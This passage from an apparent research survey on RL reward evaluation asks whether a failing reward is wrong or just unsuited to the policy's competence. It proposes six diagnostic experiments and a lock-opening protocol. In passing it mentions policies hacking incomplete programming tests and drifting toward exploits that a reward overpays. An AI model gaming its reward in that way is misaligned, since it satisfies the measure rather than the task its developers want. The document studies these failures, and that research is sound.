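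The navigation experiments described earlier compared an adaptive reward with three fixed ones: the original sparse reward, a reward that met the same constraints without maximising informativeness, and a reward that maximised an older measure of informativeness. The comparison with the third is the most relevant because the older measure ignores the learner's current policy. Learning was faster with the adaptive reward than with this third one, on average over 40 runs in the four-room grid and 30 in the corridor.

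The teacher normally recomputed the reward every 5 episodes. Recomputing it much less often made the results less variable and did not affect overall performance, so the reward evidently didn't need to be updated for every small change in the policy. The experiments show that rewards chosen to maximise the criterion teach well, but they don't test whether the criterion would correctly rank a few handwritten rewards.

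### Evidence from a policy's own outputs

Some useful checks need only a sample of the policy's outputs. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) wanted to reward a model for reaching correct answers with less text. Before any training, they scored eight stored attempts at each of 3,000 problems under several candidate rewards. They called a problem dead if all eight attempts got the same score, because the model would then learn nothing from it under GRPO.

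The model solved 56.8% of these problems on all eight attempts and 17.4% on none, so an ordinary pass-or-fail reward would have given all eight attempts the same score on 74.2% of the problems. A reward with one length limit for every problem did so on about 52%. When each problem had its own limit, based on the lengths of the model's correct answers, the share fell to about 1%.

This count takes little compute, and it depends on the policy because a stronger or weaker model would produce different attempts. But it measures only whether there is a signal, not whether the signal favors better attempts. For example, rewarding each attempt by coin flip would leave hardly any problems dead, even though the rewards would be unrelated to the quality of the attempts.

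Jayabahu and Adeleke warn that a signal in stored attempts doesn't guarantee that training will follow it, and their results support this. When they trained models on refined versions of the individual limits, the best version shortened the reasoning by 4.5%, compared with 5.9% for a simple length penalty.

The usual check on a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores the preferred answer above the others. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that takes the policy into account. It does not count a ranking error if every worse answer still scores below the policy's current average reward. Those answers have a negative advantage, so training will usually make them less likely anyway.

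Suppose a reward model gives a good answer 0.3 and a bad one 0.4. The error counts if the policy's average reward is 0.2, because training may then encourage the bad answer. It doesn't count if the average is 0.6. The same reward model can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

To test this, four language models were trained on each of 13 reward models, with three runs for each pair. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in the true objective better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce did not help consistently. The four models came from different families and sizes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the measure can follow one model as it improves.

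An experimenter can also track the reward's errors during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small model on mathematics, rewarding each answer with a much larger judge model's estimate of the probability that it was correct. They also checked every answer against the answer key, but did not use these checks for training. Both work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, and each of their findings comes from a single training run.

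On the full set of training problems, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. The model gained 4.65 points on a separate test, almost the same as the 4.75 it gained from training on the answer key. On problems that the model mostly failed, the judge overestimated the average chance of success at 28%, while the true accuracy was 17%. On this set, failed answers also earned credit for how far they got before the first error. Correct answers then earned an average of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than the answer key's 1 and 0. The model gained 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for the answer key, though the difference is within the noise.

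The reward's error therefore depended on how hard the problems were for the policy. The comparison varied the problems but not the starting policy, so it doesn't show how the error would change as a policy gets stronger.

The order of a judge's scores is also more useful to track for GRPO than their average error. If a judge adds 0.2 to the score of every answer to a problem, subtracting the group's mean removes the error completely, but mistakes in the order remain. In groups of eight with one correct answer, the judge ranked that answer highest 59% of the time, compared with 52% for reading the probabilities from the same underlying model in the ordinary way.

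### Measures that leave out the learner

Other measures are meant to give a reward the same rating whichever policy learns from it. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue that judging a reward by training on it mixes up the quality of the reward with the success of the training. This objection is fair if the aim is to check whether the reward specifies the goal correctly. But measuring a reward's usefulness requires measuring how the reward and the training interact.

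Their alternative, the policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC), works from pairs of recorded attempts, one better and one worse:

1. Estimate the value of each action from the better attempts, treating them as the work of an expert.
2. Train a policy to imitate the worse attempts.
3. Improve this policy in small steps towards the expert, saving a series of policies from worst to best.
4. Rank these policies by the return that each earns under the candidate reward.
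5. Calculate the rank correlation between this order and the known order, averaged over starting situations.

A coefficient of 1 means the reward ranks the policies correctly, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse order. The table shows results for a small grid where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. It also includes TAC, which compares rankings of recorded attempts, and STARC, a distance from the true reward, negated so that higher is better.

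| Candidate reward | PPAC | TAC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| True reward with potential-based shaping | 0.98 | 1.00 | −1.32 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.64 | 1.00 | −1.66 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.48 | 1.00 | −1.73 |
| Constant reward | −0.94 | −1.00 | −1.60 |

PPAC separated the misspecified rewards from the true one more clearly than TAC did, but PPAC relies on a good estimate of the expert's values. Wang and colleagues note that a high coefficient is evidence of a reward's quality only in situations that the recorded attempts cover.

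PPAC uses policies of different strengths but averages over them, so it can't show how usefulness changes with competence. An experimenter could calculate the correlation separately for the weaker and stronger policies in the series. That would show at what level of competence the reward starts to rank policies wrongly, but not how quickly any of them would learn from it.

STARC belongs to a family of reward distances that began with EPIC. According to Wang and colleagues, EPIC first removes potential-based shaping from two rewards, then measures how well they correlate over a fixed set of state transitions. A later version, DARD, uses only transitions that can happen, and STARC generalises both. In theory, the shaped reward in the table should have a distance of zero, so its score of −1.32 may reflect the difficulty of estimating the distance.

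None of these distances takes a learner as input, and they ignore potential-based shaping by design. The helpful potential from the corridor with a blank critic and its harmful, wrong-signed counterpart therefore both give shaped rewards at distance zero from the task reward. The partial-credit reward has a single distance from the true reward, but its effect ranges from a loss to more than three times the true reward's gain, depending on the policy.

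The distances and rankings can still be the right tool for checking which behavior a reward function favors. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) used TAC for evaluation because training policies would have taken too many resources. Its stated aim was to produce rewards that match the true objective, rather than rewards that can train policies.

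## Experiments that would separate the two explanations

When a reward fails to improve a policy, the reward may be wrong, or it may be unsuited to that policy's level of competence. Both can be true at once, and a single training curve usually fits either explanation. The six experiments below would help to tell them apart. Each changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, and the expected result differs between the two explanations. All six need a measure of the true objective that is separate from the training reward.

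| Test | Held fixed | Varied | Prediction if the reward doesn't suit the policy's competence | Prediction if the reward is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward as a control | Task, algorithm, budget | Reward and starting checkpoint | The true reward also fails for the weak policy | The true reward works where the other one fails |
| Later starts | Weak policy, reward, algorithm | The state in which attempts begin | The reward begins to teach | The policy learns the wrong behaviour |
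| Removal midway | The learner at the moment of the switch | Whether the extra reward stays | Little changes | The true objective rises |
| Longer training | Weak policy, reward, algorithm | Budget | The weak policy catches up | The gap stays or grows |
| Starting probability | Network, reward, algorithm, budget | How often the policy already shows the target behaviour | Gains appear once the behaviour is common enough | The policy still drifts towards whatever the reward overpays |
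| Shared attempts | Stored attempts and their scores | The learner | A weak learner improves on a stronger policy's attempts, if its own attempts were the obstacle | Weak and strong learners both move towards the overpaid attempts |

### The true reward as a control

Any comparison of rewards across checkpoints should include the true objective as one of the training rewards. If a weak policy learns nothing from the true objective either, the other rewards may still be wrong, but an error in them isn't needed to explain why they failed. If the policy does learn from the true objective, the fault lies with the other rewards. That fault may be a wrong ranking, but a reward that ranks every answer correctly can also teach slowly if its scores are too close together.

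Plotting the training reward alongside the true objective can help separate the two explanations. If the reward is uninformative, neither should change much, but if it is wrong, the training reward can rise while the true objective stays flat or falls. Razin and colleagues saw something like the second pattern when they trained several language models on four public reward models, with three runs for each pair. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard benchmark had the highest reward variance for every language model. Its reward increased the most during training, but this didn't lead to a higher true objective.

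The best of the four reward models differed from one language model to another. This experiment is close to the one proposed here, but the language models came from different families and sizes, so they differed in more than competence. Razin and colleagues trained on the true objective in separate experiments. In their OLMo-2 study, Mao and colleagues trained different checkpoints of one model with a correct reward, but the only other reward they used was random.

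### Starting closer to success

A weak policy may learn nothing from a reward because it never reaches the states where the reward varies. The experimenter can start it in those states, for example with the key already in the robot's hand. The policy should then begin to learn the task if the reward was correct but uninformative. A wrong reward may also start to change the policy, but it will produce the wrong behavior.

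One test would train the same policy from the same starting points, once with a correct reward and once with a reward that has a known error. Solution prefixes, such as those of Beliaev, have already made a correct reward useful to models that could rarely solve the problems unaided. No known study has included both rewards.

The starting states have to be ones where the error matters. If a reward function gives too much reward to an exploit near the beginning of a task, starting near the end will hide the error and make the reward function look merely uninformative. Using several starting points is therefore safer.

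### Removing a reward midway

When an extra reward seems to have stopped helping, the experimenter can copy the whole learner partway through training, then train one copy with the extra reward and the other with the task reward alone. If the extra reward has become redundant, the two copies should do about equally well. If it is wrong, removing it should improve performance on the true objective. Removing a reward that once helped but has become distracting would also improve performance, so the experimenter needs to repeat the comparison with an earlier copy of the learner.

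Some studies have run parts of this test. When Beigi and colleagues replaced incomplete programming tests with complete ones, hacking soon became rare, as one would expect after correcting a wrong reward. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) describes a robot that switches from an inaccurate dense reward to a sparse one. It compares switching with using each reward alone and with using a dense reward calculated from the simulator's true state. The last condition is valuable because it removes the error but keeps the reward dense. However, the study scored all the policies with a dense reward, and this test needs a direct measure of task success.

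*AtomicRL* (2026) reports that dense rewards helped a robot policy while its success rate was low, but helped less as the policy improved. The method therefore steadily reduces the weight of the dense rewards during training. This gradual schedule is sensible for training a robot, but it gives no clean before-and-after comparison. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) uses the opposite order, starting with sparse reward and adding potential-based shaping later. This order could test whether a policy that has already learned the task gains anything from the extra reward.

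The replacement reward also matters. In a small experiment by Mao and colleagues, five runs received a correct reward for 50 steps and a random one for the next 450. Two reached 78.5% and 90.5% accuracy by step 100 but ended at 1.0% and 3.0%. The other three ended between 54.0% and 90.5%. The random reward could have caused the collapses, so they don't show how much the correct reward was still contributing. Switching to the task reward instead avoids this problem.

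If a wrong reward has made good behaviour very rare, the task reward will take a long time to bring it back, so a short run after the switch may show no recovery even if a longer one would.

### Training for longer

If a weak policy learns slowly from a correct reward, enough training should let it catch up with a stronger one. More training won't help if the reward favours the wrong behaviour, but in practice a policy can also get stuck under a correct reward.

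*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) gives an example. An agent sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, of which it chooses about half and the rest are random. In one task, it earns 1 if the sequence ends with an even number of 1s. In another, it earns 1 if the sequence forms a binary number divisible by 3. The rewards are correct, and networks of the same kind can track both tasks perfectly when trained with labels. Scores are fractions of the best possible success rate.

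| Training | Even number of 1s | Divisible by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| A2C, a simple policy gradient method with a critic | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| A2C, five times the budget | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| PPO, ordinary budget | 0.79 | 0.96 |

With the longer budget, A2C nearly solved the division task but made no progress on the task that rewards an even number of 1s. A wrong reward is a less likely reason for this failure than the policy's inability to keep count. Until the policy keeps count, 0 and 1 earn reward equally often, so it has little to learn from. Potential-based shaping calculated from the best possible play supports this explanation, because it got the network to keep track of the count. The prediction about longer training, used alone, would have made the reward look wrong.

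In a small environment, the experimenter can calculate the best policy for a reward instead of training an agent to find it. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) uses this method to teach students. An agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid to reach a goal with a reward of 10, and each ordinary step gives a reward of −0.1. Students change the reward for the two pits from −10 to either 5 or 20, and in both cases the agent may learn to jump into a pit.

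With the tool's discount of 0.95, walking to the goal has a return of 6.38 from the start. Jumping into the nearest pit has a return of 4.00 if the pit's reward is 5, and 16.86 if it is 20. An agent that jumps into the pit has explored too little if the reward is 5, because the best policy still goes to the goal, but is doing what the reward function favours if the reward is 20.

### Changing the policy or its attempts

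The most direct test of whether a reward requires some initial success before a policy can learn from it is to change only the starting probability of the target behaviour. Clay and colleagues largely ran this test for correct rewards in their film quotation experiment. But the imitation training that changes this probability can also change the probabilities of other behaviours. In mathematics, it may also teach the policy part of the method.

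The experimenter can also make an exploit more common before training. This should make a wrong reward fail sooner, but it should make little difference when the reward is correct, because the exploit then gets no reward. Egashira and colleagues made a similar comparison between over-rewarded phrases, but they relied on existing differences in how often the model used them.

Training a weak and a strong policy on the same answers would separate two ways in which competence could matter. A weak policy may fail to learn because it never writes a good answer, or because it can't learn from one. Suppose the strong policy writes the answers, and both policies train on them with the same scores. If the weak policy now improves, the lack of good answers was the obstacle. If only the strong policy improves, the two policies differ in how they learn from the same answers and scores.

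Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same stored attempts, but with random scores, so their experiment can't show how either checkpoint would respond to a correct or a wrong reward. No known study has trained weak and strong learners on the same attempts with both kinds of reward. Results from stored attempts may not carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the attempts come from a different policy and don't change as the learner improves.

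### A proposed protocol

The experiment in this section is a proposal, and the percentages for its outcomes are calculations with exact gradients. Nobody has run it.

The task is to open a lock with six stages, each with three buttons. One button moves the attempt to the next stage, and the other two end it. At the sixth stage, one of the wrong buttons also sounds an alarm. The policy has a separate adjustable logit for each button at each stage, so its success rate is the product of six probabilities.

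This makes it possible to calculate success exactly, without test attempts, which can introduce errors. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that its evaluation had kept the first attempts to finish across 16 parallel environments, which gave too much weight to short, successful ones. Correcting this lowered one success rate from 0.845 to 0.787.

There are two starting policies. The weak one presses every button with equal probability and opens the lock in 0.14% of attempts. The competent one presses the right button 70% of the time at each stage and succeeds in 11.8%. Each trains on four rewards:

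| Reward | Lock opened | Alarm | Any other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail (the true reward) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit | 1 | 5/6 | Stages passed, divided by 6 |
| Pass-or-fail with an error | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Partial credit with an error | 1 | 1.5 | Stages passed, divided by 6 |

The experimenter divides the two erroneous rewards by 1.5 so that every reward runs from 0 to 1. The experimenter should not rescale the rewards separately for each starting policy, because that would amplify rare signals for the weak policy and hide some of the difference under study.

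Training samples attempts in groups of 16, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and uses a learning rate of 0.1. Each combination of reward and starting policy gets 20 runs of 5,000 updates, with the same 20 random seeds used for every combination. The success rate is recorded after 500 updates and at the end of each run.

In 40 more runs, the weak policy starts every attempt at the sixth stage and trains for 500 updates on one of the two pass-or-fail rewards. For the removal test, the experimenter waits 2,500 updates, copies each weak policy training on partial credit, with or without the error, and trains the copy on the true reward for another 2,500 updates. This adds 40 runs, for a total of 240 runs and about 15 million short attempts, which an ordinary computer can handle.

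The calculations give these success rates for the weak policy under the pass-or-fail rewards:

| Training | True reward | Reward with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 updates | 0.19% | 0.22% |
| 1,750 updates | about 1% | about 10% |
| 5,000 updates | 98% | below 1% |
| 500 updates from the sixth stage (success from there, initially 33%) | 98% | 3% |

After 500 updates, the two rewards look equally useless. After 1,750, the wrong one looks better because the extra reward it gives helps the policy learn the first five stages before the alarm dominates its behavior. An experimenter who stopped there would choose the wrong reward. Starting training at the sixth stage shows the difference within 500 updates.

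Removing partial credit at update 2,500 should affect the weak policy differently depending on whether the reward contains the error. Without the error, partial credit should already have raised the policy's success rate above 90%, so removing it should change little. With the error, the success rate should be near 1% before the removal and rise above 90% afterward.

The protocol also tests whether the ranking of two rewards depends on competence. After 500 updates, partial credit should bring the weak policy to roughly 10%, compared with 0.19% for the true reward. It should bring the competent policy to only about 73%, compared with 87% for the true reward. Both rewards have the right optimum, so the reversal can't be due to a wrong one.

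The experimenter fixes the following decision rule before any run:

- Call a pass-or-fail reward uninformative to the weak policy if it adds less than one percentage point in 500 updates, raises success from the sixth stage above one third, and ends above 50% after 5,000 updates.
- Call it wrong if it lowers success from the sixth stage below one third and ends below 50%.
- Call a partial-credit reward redundant if removing it changes final success by less than 5 points, and harmful if removing it adds more than 20.
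- Say that the ranking reverses if partial credit beats the true reward for the weak policy and loses to it for the competent one after 500 updates.
- Require every condition to hold in at least 16 of the 20 runs, and otherwise record the result as undecided.

If two rewards were equally good, one would beat the other in 16 or more of 20 paired runs only about 1.2% of the time. Smaller experiments can't be this strict. Mao and colleagues note that with four pairs of runs, their two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.125, even if all four differences point the same way.

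The rule should also stay the same after the results are known. *Satisfied, Not Solving* discloses that it redefined one of its formulas because the original didn't fit three early runs, and it excludes those runs as evidence.

A lock is a very simple task, and this policy can't apply what it learns at one stage to another. The protocol would show whether the tests correctly identify rewards whose type is already known, but not how often each type occurs in language model training.

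### Confounds

Allchin compared A2C and PPO under two ways of assigning credit for the final reward to earlier steps. The choice of algorithm affected how well the network tracked the hidden state much more than the choice of credit scheme did. A reward that seems uninformative may therefore be uninformative only with one algorithm. Tuning can also make a reward seem uninformative. Mao and colleagues chose their learning rate after 1,224 exploratory runs, all on mid-training checkpoints, and the same rate may not have worked as well for the weaker checkpoints.

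The lock example shows that the better reward can change with the length of training. Bahrpeyma also warns that choosing a reward by short runs is sensitive to the random seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward with and without an added term, and finds that repeated runs differed from each other by more than the two rewards did. Testing each trained model on more questions doesn't reduce this variation, so the sample size that matters is the number of training runs.

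If a model has already seen the test problems, memorised answers can make a wrong reward look useful, as they probably did for Qwen on MATH-500. Later checkpoints have also had more chances to see the test, so a reward can seem to become more useful with competence when only memorisation has increased. Testing on new problems reduces this risk. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment by Mingqi Wu and colleagues in which Qwen2.5 trained on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave lasting gains, while random and incorrect ones did not. But new problems can resemble old ones, so the model may still have practised the method they require.

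Razin and colleagues used a reward model to stand in for human preferences, which is a reasonable way to study how training behaves. But if that model shares a bias with the rewards under test, such as a preference for long answers, a policy that learns the bias will appear to improve. Bahrpeyma notes that training on human preferences usually has no separate task reward to check against. The six tests are therefore most reliable on tasks such as arithmetic or the lock, where success has an exact definition.

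No finite run can prove that a reward would never help. If a policy makes 80,000 attempts without a success, its success rate is probably below 0.004%, but it may not be zero. Under Razin and colleagues' theorems, learning from a perfectly accurate reward can also be arbitrarily slow, so for any training budget, some useful rewards will look useless. A negative result should therefore state its limits, for example that the reward added less than one point in 500 updates to a policy that began at 0.14%. Starting the policy closer to success can often show whether the reward helps sooner than a longer run would, because the policy no longer has to find the reward by chance.
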